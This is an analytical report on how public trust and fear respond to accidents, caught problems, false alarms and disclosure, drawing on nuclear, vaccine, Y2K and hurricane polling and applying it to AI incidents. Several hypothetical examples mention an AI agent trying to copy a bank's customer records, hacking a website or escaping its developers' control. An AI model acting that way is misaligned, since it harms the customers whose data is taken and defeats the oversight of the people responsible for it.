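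This agrees with the broader argument in *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) that long swings in American opinion follow perceived energy scarcity more than perceived risk. De Kirby and Nordhaus want more nuclear power, and Bisconti has long worked with the industry, so all three have reason to play down accidents, but the dates in the table still support them. An accident can also do slow damage, for example by leading to new rules that make plants more expensive, and we can't rule this out from poll figures alone.

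After Chernobyl, support for new nuclear plants fell from 28% to 19% in under three weeks, and by 1990 it had recovered by only three points. The accident deepened existing opposition. In the ABC News series, 65% of Americans already opposed new plants three years before it, although HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes Chernobyl as the point when a majority first did.

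The measured fall in American support for nuclear power after Fukushima depends on the date of the earlier poll. In the ABC News series, support dropped 11 points from July 2008 to April 2011, and strong opposition rose from 23% to 47%. In the CBS News polling that Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues report in *Poll*, support fell 14 points, from 57% in 2008 to 43% in March 2011. Some of that support may have gone before the tsunami, because Gallup has found that Americans favour nuclear energy more when oil is expensive, and the oil price peaked in July 2008. *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* (Koch, 2011) gives the best-timed comparison, a Pew series in which support fell eight points, from 47% in October 2010 to 39% in March 2011.

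Researchers disagree about how long that fall lasted. Gallup surveyed Americans just before the disaster and again a year later, in 2012, and found almost identical attitudes. Innovation News Network describes another set of yearly surveys, in which support was fairly high from 2006 to 2010 and fell significantly after the accident. Gallup's result is better evidence about the first year because of when its surveys were taken. Neither result provides much evidence about later years, when oil prices and other influences were also changing.

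The same accident can affect public opinion differently in different countries. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* compares polls from before and after Three Mile Island. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France it fell, if anything, although 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic and only 13% thought their country was immune. French opposition had been declining since 1977, and the accident did not stop the decline. After Fukushima, Reuters reported that most French people wanted to keep nuclear power, and Bloomberg reported that anti-nuclear feeling was growing in Sweden.

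### Did American opinion take forty years to recover?

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) warns that one visible failure can damage trust in a new technology for a very long time. Its example is Three Mile Island. It says opposition rose steadily after the accident and public sentiment took more than forty years to recover. For the rise in opposition, it cites the review in Resources, but that review says support fell sharply, partly recovered, fell again and partly recovered again, all within ten months.

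The source cited for the forty-year recovery is Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, which reports that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2025. But Gallup first asked the question in 1994, 15 years after the Three Mile Island accident, so its data can't show whether support has returned to its level before the accident. Support was already at 57% in 1994, and it reached 62% in 2010.

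The claim holds up better in polls about building more plants. Support was 61% in the 1976 Harris poll and 44% in 2008. It reached 59% in 2025, about 46 years after the accident, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. But Pew worded its question differently, and HuffPost mentions a 2010 poll in which 70% supported new plants.

One of the few polling benchmarks from just before the Three Mile Island accident is a question about having a nuclear plant in one's own area. In October 1978, five months before the accident, Harris found that 56% opposed a local plant and 35% supported one. Opposition was 63% in Gallup's 2001 poll. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% were opposed and 45% were in favour. Opinion in 2026 was therefore only slightly better than before the accident,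 when most of the public already opposed local plants.

*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports the highest figure, with 77% in favour of nuclear energy, up from about half in 1983. Everyone in the survey was either for or against, which raises the figure compared with Gallup's, where some people had no opinion. Bisconti also found that people who saw energy as a very serious problem were more than twice as likely to be strongly in favour (44% compared with 20%).

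Support for new nuclear plants took about forty years to return to its 1970s level, at least by some question wordings, but the accident doesn't explain all of that delay. In the Harris polls, supporters regained nearly half of their lost lead within ten months, and the deepest fall came later, when energy was plentiful again. If trust after an AI disaster followed the same pattern as after Three Mile Island, it would partly recover within months, and other things would matter more over the following decades.

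### Weeks, months and decades

An accident seems to affect the public on three time scales. Attention to the news fades over weeks, and the fear people express in polls eases over months. Baseline trust, the level trust returns to when no new event disturbs it, shifts over years or decades, if at all. Researchers can easily mistake one of these effects for another because each data source covers only some of the time scales.

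| Data | Timing | Attention (weeks) | Stated fear (months) | Baseline trust (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penmetsa and colleagues | 15 days before and after | Its rise, but not its fading | No | No |
| Tapiro and colleagues | Two weeks before, six after | No | The fall and the first six weeks of recovery | No |
| Morning Consult | January and March 2018 | No | The fall only | No |
| Harris polls | Repeatedly in 1979 | No | Yes | No |
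| AAA | Roughly yearly | No | Only if a poll happens to follow soon after | Yes, but not the cause |
| JD Power index | Yearly or less often | No | No | Yes, but not the cause |
| ABC News/Washington Post | Irregular, 1976–2011 | No | In 1979 and 1986 only | Yes, but not the cause |

Attention is the least well measured. Within two weeks of the Uber crash, Morning Consult found that 60% of adults had heard at least something about it, but the firm did not ask again later in the spring. After the first few weeks, pollsters in 1979 stopped asking how serious people thought the accident was, so nobody knows whether alarm faded as news coverage declined. It is reasonable to guess from how news works that attention lasts for weeks, but none of these polls confirms it.

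Yearly polls can miss a brief rise in fear. Suppose an accident makes an extra 10% of people afraid and this effect halves every month. After three months, the increase would be about one percentage point, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. AAA's fear figure for April 2018 is informative only because it came from an extra survey soon after the crash. If AAA had waited until the following year, it would have found 71% and could not have said whether fear had jumped and then eased or had risen gradually all along.

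The long series, by contrast, can show that baseline trust has moved, but by then there are too many possible causes. To isolate an accident's effect, pollsters would need to compare with a similar country that hadn't heard about it, but news of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reached every comparable country. Comparing France and Sweden is a partial substitute. People in both countries heard the same news but reacted differently, which suggests that existing national opinion matters about as much as the accident.

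A long period without a major accident does not necessarily rebuild trust either. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported on a survey taken twenty years after Three Mile Island. Support for nuclear power had fallen by ten points since 1989, even though American plants had no major accidents in that decade. Opposition had not changed, but the share of people who said they didn't know had doubled to about one in four.

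## Does catching a problem before it does harm reassure people or alarm them?

News of a caught problem can reassure people or alarm them, because they learn from it both that a danger exists and that someone was able to stop it. If a bank's staff catch an AI agent trying to copy customer records, the news will probably alarm readers who never imagined that an agent might do this, but it may relieve readers who assumed that agents try it every week.

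In experiments, managers' caution and openness in handling the discovery affected trust more than whether they were right. When American regulators paused a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, people lost confidence in that vaccine, but most polls found no drop in interest in vaccination in general.

### What people should conclude from one catch

Suppose that dangerous events arise at random, at an average rate of *h* a year, and that the people in charge catch each one with probability *d* before it does harm. The chance of a year with exactly one catch and no harm is

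$$P=\underbrace{hd\,e^{-hd}}_{\text{one catch}}\times\underbrace{e^{-h(1-d)}}_{\text{no harm}}=h\,d\,e^{-h}$$

Someone who knows neither *h* nor *d* can use this formula to revise their beliefs about both. For example, two people might both think *d* is either 0.5 or 0.9. The worried one thinks *h* is 1 or 4, and the relaxed one thinks it is 0.1 or 2. Each considers their four combinations of *h* and *d* equally likely. Both care about how many harmful events to expect in a year, which is *h*(1 − *d*).

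| Expected harmful events a year | Worried person | Relaxed person |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.750 | 0.315 |
| Just after a catch, at the start of the year | 0.826 | 0.464 |
| After a year with one catch and no harm | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| After a year with no catch and no harm | 0.343 | 0.104 |

After a year with one catch, both people have more confidence in the detection, and their belief that *d* is 0.9 has risen from 50% to 64%. Their average estimates of the danger, *h*, have moved in opposite directions and now almost match. The worried person is reassured, with an estimate that has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5, while the relaxed person is alarmed, with an estimate that has risen from 1.05 to 1.52.

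The worried person's relief comes mainly from the year without harm. The catch itself slightly raises that person's alarm at first, so a poll taken within days of the news should find more alarm than one taken a year later. A year without any news would have reassured both people more than the year with a catch, because it suggests that dangerous events are rare. A catch is more reassuring than no news only for people who are already fairly sure how often danger arises. It changes only their view of detection, and their estimate of yearly harm falls by 19%.

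A company that wanted only to keep the public calm might therefore hide the problems it catches. Hiding them works only while people take silence to mean nothing happened. Once people suspect the company of hiding problems, a year without reported problems is much weaker evidence of safety.

This calculation, like the earlier one about clean years, assumes that people reason perfectly. Real people may give too much weight to the danger or to the fact that the problem was caught.

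### Narrow escapes

Most research on how people react to a disaster that did not happen is about cases where luck prevented it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In a successful defence, by contrast, somebody's skill or preparation prevents the disaster.

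Near misses tend to make people less careful. In an earlier study, summarised by Newswise, the same three researchers asked members of the public and professional risk experts to make choices about flood insurance and hurricanes. Those who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance than those who had not had that experience, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate for the next one, and the experts made the same mistake as the public.

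How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. They found this in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon-Merrill, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". She thinks near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is.

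The bank from the earlier example could describe the incident either way. Customers will probably see the bank as resilient if it says that its monitoring system stopped the agent within seconds, but as vulnerable if it says that an employee who happened to be working late noticed something odd. No records left the bank in either version.

These results may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, people in Florida already know roughly how often hurricanes come, so a narrow escape teaches them little about the frequency of the danger. In the calculation above, a catch is most reassuring when it teaches people little about frequency. Few people know how often AI agents try to steal data, so their first news of an attempt could raise their estimate a lot. Second, buying insurance and evacuating depend on how people perceive the risk. Nobody manages a hurricane, so these choices don't measure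 trust in a manager.

An experiment on computer security suggests the opposite. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, found that people who had a near miss chose safer responses when the researchers described the outcomes as gains. One possible reason is that a close call is more useful as a warning when people can prevent the next event, as computer users can with an attack but nobody can with a hurricane.

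Real escapes may also have smaller effects than imagined ones. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019 while the storm was heading towards them. It never made landfall there. Among the 255 people interviewed again several months later, average worry about flooding had fallen only from 2.6 to 2.4. Their concern about the consequences, their estimates of the chance of a flood and their expected repair costs had not changed significantly. The small fall in worry is poor evidence of complacency, because people worry more about floods while a hurricane is approaching and the researchers had no measure of worry from before the storm formed.

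Organisations can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. If so, a near miss could reassure the public even when managers have not fixed the problem behind it.

### False alarms and cover-ups

The best evidence on trust comes from experiments by White and Eiser, which used four terms from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a real signal from noise. A manager who judges a situation dangerous scores a "hit" if the danger is real, as in a successful defence, and a "false alarm" if it is not. A manager who judges a situation safe gives a correct "all clear" if it is safe and commits a "miss" if it is not.

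In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, about 64 people read about eight events at a nuclear plant and rated how each would change their trust in its managers, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each outcome had two versions, one in which the managers were open about what had happened and one in which they were not. In the open version of the false alarm, for example, managers shut down the plant and warned residents, and the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. In the concealed version, they evacuated staff because of a suspected fire, found none and did not tell the neighbours.

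| Events compared | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Managers were open | +0.22 |
| Managers were not open | −0.80 |
| Managers judged it dangerous (hits and false alarms) | +0.37 |
| Managers judged it safe (all clears and misses) | about −0.95 |
| Managers were right (hits and all clears) | −0.19 |
| Managers were wrong (false alarms and misses) | −0.39 |

The −1.96 that the paper prints for the fourth row must be a misprint, because the other averages imply about −0.95. Openness and caution both made a large difference to trust, but whether the managers were right made little difference. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

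An open false alarm raised trust more than an open hit did. This makes sense if people judge both the managers and the plant, though it would be odd if they were rewarding accuracy. Both events show that the managers are alert, but a hit also shows that something at the plant was dangerous. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a false alarm can raise *d* without raising *h*. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) explains the effect by diagnosticity, which is compatible with this reading, but people would have to rate the plant and its managers separately to confirm it.

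Concealment damaged trust most when it hid a missed danger. Trust fell much less when managers admitted to wrongly ignoring signs of corrosion in a storage tank, even though the mistake had released poison into the environment. Eiser and White report similar patterns for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. In another study, when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell, and trust in doctors generally fell by a smaller amount.

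Participants were reading about false alarms at an imaginary power plant, so the alarms did not disrupt their own lives. If a company took a popular chatbot offline over a fault that turned out not to exist, it would interrupt the work of millions of people, and some of them might be less forgiving than the participants were.

They also read about only one false alarm at a plant, whereas the villagers in the fable stop listening after several. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the first false alarm could raise trust and the second could lower it. Suppose there are three kinds of manager: careless ones who ignore most warning signs, careful ones who act on good evidence, and jumpy ones who act on any sign.

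| Kind of manager | Chance of a false alarm each year | Belief at the start | After one false alarm | After a second the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 5% | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| Careful | 20% | 45% | 52% | 33% |
| Jumpy | 60% | 10% | 35% | 65% |

The first false alarm nearly rules out carelessness, so people become more likely to think that the manager is careful. The second makes them less likely to think so, because it is better evidence of bad judgement than of care. With other numbers, this drop could start after an earlier or later alarm, but it would still happen as long as jumpy managers raise more false alarms than careful ones.

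Evidence from real evacuations is limited to a single false alarm. Dillon-Merrill describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again for Hurricane Fran later that year. But people can see on a weather map that a hurricane came close. Outsiders have no similar way to check that an AI company's false alarm was reasonable, so they might lose patience with AI companies sooner.

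### Who breaks the news

A company should lose less trust by reporting its own flaw than by waiting for a journalist to find it. White and Eiser varied how open managers were but did not say who had uncovered the concealed events, so their results support this only indirectly. A direct test would describe the same flaw to all participants and vary only who announced it.

Some rough numbers show why the announcer should matter. Suppose candid companies disclose 90% of their flaws and secretive ones disclose 30%, that both have equally many flaws, and that outsiders are equally likely to find any flaw a company has kept quiet about. Then

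$$\text{company reports it:}\quad \frac{0.9}{0.3}=3 \qquad\qquad \text{outsiders expose it:}\quad \frac{0.7}{0.1}=7$$

A voluntary report multiplies the odds that the company is candid by 3, while an exposure multiplies the odds that it is secretive by 7, so being caught hurts the company more than reporting helps it. If a law forced every company to disclose, a report would be almost no evidence of candour, because secretive companies would make the same reports. Exposure would do even more damage, since the company would also have broken the law.

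What a company reports also matters. Any company is happy to announce that its monitoring worked, so doing so is weak evidence of honesty. Admitting a miss is stronger evidence, but people also learn that the company let something dangerous through. That may be why a miss at the nuclear plant still lowered trust even when it was openly reported.

Public reaction can also be mixed when outsiders find a flaw before anyone is harmed. If a university team discovers that a company's chatbot leaks private messages, people have reason to think better of university researchers and worse of the company. They could then trust the company less while feeling somewhat safer about AI overall.

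### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six cases of a rare and severe blood clot, including one death, had been reported, and Americans had received nearly 7 million doses. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning, according to CNN (2021). Regulators acted when the known harm was less than one case per million doses, but because some harm had already been done, this is not a pure example of catching a problem before it does harm.

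Trust in the vaccine itself fell immediately. The Washington Times (2021) reported an Economist/YouGov poll showing that the share of adults who considered it safe fell from 52% to 37%, while the share who considered it unsafe rose from 26% to 39%. Hamel, Lopes and colleagues (2021) found in *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* that 46% were at least somewhat confident it was safe, compared with 69% each for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Part of that gap probably existed before the pause, since the earlier YouGov figure was only 52%.

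Confidence did not recover quickly when the pause ended. KFF (2021), the health research organisation that ran the survey, found no significant change in views of the vaccine's safety during its two weeks of interviews. But the interviews ended on 29 April, six days after the agencies cleared the vaccine, so a slower recovery would not have shown up in the results.

Attitudes to vaccination in general held up much better. The best-timed evidence comes from four universities that surveyed more than 18,750 people between 1 and 26 April, covering the days before, during and after the pause. *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (Kulke, 2021) reports that they found no negative effect, and that slightly more unvaccinated people favoured vaccination immediately after the pause began. SurveyMonkey and Outbreaks Near Me (2021), which surveyed more than 40,000 people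 a week, also found that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply but wider confidence did not change much.

A more optimistic poll deserves less weight. In the de Beaumont Foundation's *New Poll* (2021), 76% of registered voters said the pause did not make them less likely to get vaccinated, and the foundation concluded that Americans saw the pause as proof of rigorous monitoring. The question relied on respondents to judge how an event had affected them, which people do badly. The foundation was also polling to find messages that would promote vaccination.

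Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, called the evidence mixed, mainly because the KFF survey found more worry about side effects. Among adults who were not ready to be vaccinated right away, the share who worried about serious side effects rose from 70% in March to 81% in April. Some of this rise may have come from a change in who was in the group. The share of adults who were vaccinated or eager to be rose from 61% to 64% over the same month, so the reluctant group shrank from about 39% of adults to 36%. If everyone who left the group had been unworried, the worried share of the rest would have risen to about 76% without anyone becoming more afraid, which would explain about half of the increase.

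The rest of the rise in worry was probably real, especially among women, who had suffered most of the reported clots. Among reluctant women, worry rose from 77% to 92%. Yet the share of all women who were vaccinated or eager to be rose from 61% to 66%, while the share of men rose from 62% to 63%. Chance could explain the difference between the sexes, but there is no sign that women held back. People seem to have become more worried about the risk without generally turning away from vaccination.

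Some people did say the news had made them less likely to want any vaccine. They made up 7% of unvaccinated adults, or about 3% of all adults, since 56% had already had at least one dose. Another 9% of unvaccinated adults said they were less likely to want the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but not other vaccines. Among unvaccinated Hispanic women, 18% said they were less likely to want any vaccine.

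The polls also can't show what would have happened without the pause. Enthusiasm for vaccination had been growing for months, and by late April every adult was eligible. Hamel and colleagues thought enthusiasm might be leveling off, so the pause could have slowed the growth slightly without reversing it.

People could also easily reject this vaccine because Pfizer and Moderna offered alternatives. If it had been the only one, the same news might have kept many more people from being vaccinated, or people might have accepted the risk and thought less about it.

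An AI company that announces a flaw in its own model is in a harder position than either Johnson & Johnson or the regulators were in 2021. Johnson & Johnson made the vaccine and regulators caught the problem, so people could lose trust in the company and still trust the regulators. An AI company that checks its own model both creates the danger and catches it. The vaccine polls suggest that people will trust its product less, but they are little help in estimating how much credit the company would get for finding the flaw. If an independent auditor found the same flaw, the situation would be closer to the vaccine pause.

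### Defences that hide the danger

Some defences work so well that people later doubt there was any danger. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and could have read "00" as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

The quiet night was much weaker evidence than it seemed that the danger had been exaggerated, because calm can follow either a false warning or one that people heeded. Suppose the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious trouble if the danger was real, and there would certainly have been no serious trouble if it was exaggerated. Someone who started with even odds should then have lowered the chance that the danger was real only from 50% to 47%.

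Comparisons between countries are more informative. Sceptics pointed out that some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers and often used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Both arguments have some force, but neither could have reached most of the people who only noticed that the power stayed on.

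People make a similar mistake when protecting their own property. In simulated hurricane seasons, they decide how much to invest in protection based on the losses they have suffered and give little weight to the losses that earlier protection prevented, so protection that stops all damage can look like a waste of money.

If AI developers prevent accidents but never mention the problems they catch, the public may conclude after several quiet years that the precautions were never needed and that those who warned of danger should not be trusted next time. Publishing details of what the developers caught would give people a reason to keep supporting the precautions, but it would also alarm anyone who had thought the danger was rare.

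### What people say would raise their trust

People say they want safeguards, but there is little evidence of how much safeguards raise trust. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and about nine in ten said that mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust.

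This is good evidence that Australians approve of these measures. In the same survey, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, so they are evidently willing to give something up for safety. The survey is weaker evidence about future trust, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing that an audit would be reassuring, and they probably imagined a strict audit that the company passed. A real audit may be lax, or may find something frightening.

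A safeguard also can't reassure people who have never heard of it. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), a survey of 2,010 people, only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan.

Incident reporting is the measure most likely to disappoint. As a lasting policy, it resembles the kind of good news that raised trust most in White and Eiser's earlier work on nuclear plants. But it also produces a stream of reports about things that went wrong or nearly did. The first year's reports might lower trust in AI companies among people who supported the rule because they thought dangerous events were rare, and raise it among people who had assumed the worst.

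Other measures have some experimental support. In White and Eiser's experiments, admitting mistakes and acting on uncertain warnings raised or protected trust. People also expected fewer errors from a government algorithm when a person made the final decision. To test the Australians' prediction, researchers could tell a random half of a sample about a real audit, including what it found, and ask everyone a few months later how far they trust the company. The answers would be most useful if the researchers first asked participants how often they thought the company's systems did something dangerous.

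## Does the public panic after a safety incident?

People rarely panic in emergencies, if panic means fleeing wildly or hoarding, and there is no sign that Americans have done either over AI. Fear of AI can rise quickly in polls and news coverage. Whether that fear is excessive depends on how dangerous AI is, which experts disagree about.

### Three things people call panic

Disaster researchers use "panic" to mean reckless behaviour, such as trampling other people at an exit. Evidence of panic after an AI incident would be crowds emptying shops or rushing to withdraw money from banks that no AI agent had affected.

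Journalists often use "panic" to mean a surge of fear, which only polls from shortly before and after an event can show. Headlines are a poor guide to public fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe that without being terrified. In the poll Jain described, far more voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct than named AI among their most important issues.

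Sociologists call public concern a "moral panic" when it exceeds the harm. The sociologist Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, gives scares about witches, drugs and sex as examples. To show that concern about AI is a moral panic, researchers would need to estimate the harm independently of how people feel about it.

All three uses of "panic" imply overreaction. Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* uses overreaction to distinguish panic from ordinary fear or flight, so someone who runs out of a burning building is not panicking.

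### Flight and hoarding

E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke describes a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky that killed 165 people. Customers in the main room lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them. More would have escaped if they had felt the urgency sooner.

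Clarke admits that nobody has done a full statistical survey of disasters. Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, and those who shoved others aside may not say so. But the same pattern appears in very different disasters, including the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) adds that people sometimes risk their lives by fleeing too late.

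*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says that people usually panic only when they think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, see the escape routes closing, believe that only flight can save them, and have no one to help them. An AI incident would hardly ever meet these conditions. Someone who reads that a model has broken into a website, for example, isn't trapped and has no reason to think that fleeing would help.

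Bank runs are a more realistic worry, and research on fires is less useful for understanding them. Once many other customers are withdrawing their money, it is prudent to withdraw one's own, so a run can happen without anyone panicking. Before 2000, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan worried that the year-2000 bug would cause a run.

### Officials who expect panic

People responsible for public safety tend to believe in mass panic anyway. In a survey by the psychologist John Drury and two colleagues, police officers and civilian safety professionals endorsed the idea but rejected the related belief that disaster victims are helpless.

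The belief that the public will panic can lead to secrecy. During the Three Mile Island accident, the utility's representatives hid the seriousness of the situation from the public and even from government officials. According to Clarke, they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke argues that such reassurance breeds distrust. White and Eiser's experiments support this, since concealing a missed danger lowered trust in a plant's managers more than anything else they tested. A company that hides an AI incident to prevent panic therefore risks a serious loss of trust to avoid something unlikely. There are better reasons to delay an announcement, such as giving engineers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

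Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, argue that elites can also cause panic, and can panic themselves. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the AI labs as "in full panic" about public hostility to AI and data centres. This is a journalist's phrase for worried executives and isn't evidence that anyone lost control. Still, executives who are afraid of the public may be tempted to tell people less.

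### How concern grows

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk to explain why some minor accidents cause enormous concern and some deadly hazards cause little. Most people learn of an event only from a report. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each pass on part of the information and choose what to stress, so the message gets stronger or weaker. People then act on the version that reaches them, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law. Their actions have costs, sometimes for companies that had nothing to do with the event. They also make news, which starts the process again.

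The framework explains reactions afterwards better than it predicts them, because almost any outcome fits either amplification or weakening. But researchers can test parts of it. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked 154 people, most of them in their early twenties, to pass information about nuclear energy or food additives along 14 chains. The first person in each chain read balanced articles and wrote a message for the next person, who read only that message and wrote a new one. Messages became more negative as they moved down the chain. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about additives.

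Jagiello and Hills split each chain at the sixth position and gave one of the two people there the original articles as well as the latest message. This person distorted far fewer statements (20% compared with 61%), but their messages in the nuclear chains were not significantly less negative. There were only seven nuclear chains, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a company should not expect a balanced fact sheet to undo the effect of a week of alarming conversation. People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages, so explaining a risk before an incident may work better than explaining it afterwards.

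Jagiello and Hills attribute the growing negativity about nuclear energy to dread, the fear of dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. The evidence for this is weaker because, although negativity rose clearly only in the nuclear chains, the difference between the nuclear and non-nuclear trends could be due to chance. If dread does matter, a story about an AI agent escaping its developers' control should spread in much the same way as the nuclear stories did.

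Repetition can also make a claim seem more plausible, whatever the evidence for it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the idea to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's post warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. The argument had hardly changed, but by 2026 many Americans had turned against data centres, so Coxon had a more receptive audience.

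A related idea, the information cascade, explains how people can each copy others for good reasons and still mislead the group. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and each sees what the earlier ones decided. If the evidence is tied, they follow their own impression. When the first two endorse the warning, the third should endorse it too, even with private doubts, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. The group settles on an answer as soon as one side leads by two, and the chance that it is the wrong answer is

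$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.31$$

A person judging alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so a million endorsements are only slightly better evidence than one. Real cascades on social media may be worse, because users rarely see how many people read a post and decided not to share it.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore little evidence for or against what Coxon wrote. The reaction of informed colleagues is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was not copying a crowd when he publicly backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Other experts think the danger is far smaller.

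### How concern fades

In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem and then loses interest in it. At first only experts care. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people are optimistic about solving the problem quickly. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news. The agencies and laws created during the alarm often remain, and the issue can return.

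Amy Orben (2020) described a similar cycle for technology. A new device or medium spreads, adults worry about its effect on the young, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they have good evidence, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. This happened with radio drama and later with social media. Orben's account fits concern about children's chatbots better than concern about AI agents that hack websites, because radio raised no closely similar concern. Past false alarms also don't show that a new concern is unfounded.

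Neither cycle has finished for AI. On Pew's measure, general concern has held steady since it jumped in 2023, with no sign that the public has grown bored or shifted its concern to a newer technology. But Downs was writing about attention, and people can stay worried about something they rarely think about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, wrote in November 2025 that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, roughly as Downs would have expected. Ten months later, Coxon's warning prompted senators from both parties to call the danger frightening. AI developers keep releasing more capable models, so the public may return to alarm repeatedly without ever reaching the end of the cycle.

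### The word as a way to dismiss people

Critics of the word "panic" object that it shifts blame from those who caused a danger to those who feared it. In 2001 about 130 people died in what the press called a stampede at a football stadium in Ghana. Clarke notes that police had fired tear gas into the crowd and that the exits were locked. Calling the deaths a panic would draw attention away from both facts. In *The truth about panic*, the psychologists Reicher, Stott and Drury ask politicians and the media not to use the word at all.

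The same thing happens with AI. An article in The Daily Wire about "AI hysteria" dismissed a whistleblower from Anthropic partly as a "27-year-old kid" who had been there only a few months. It also argued that the whistleblower never explained how AI could get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. That argument deserves an answer, but its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone is frightened.

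One could reply that concern sometimes exceeds harm and that people need a word for this. Using "panic" is fair if they also say how much concern would be right. They can't work that out from the number of victims so far, because the year-2000 bug had hardly any victims in 1998 either. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll survey were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If Hubinger's estimate is close to the truth, the other 27% were too calm, but if the real chance is near zero, most of the 73% were needlessly worried. Neither the poll nor calling the concern "panic" settles which is true.

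### Angrier, and using AI more

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* has the best figures on emotion. The researchers surveyed 4,767 American adults in late 2024 and 5,154 in July 2026, with the last responses on 1 August.

| Share of American adults | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a major AI tool | 50% | 72% |
| Use AI for work (employed adults) | 32% | 44% |
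| Are angry about AI | 19% | 30% |
| Democrats confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans confident that AI will act in the public interest | 45% | 56% |

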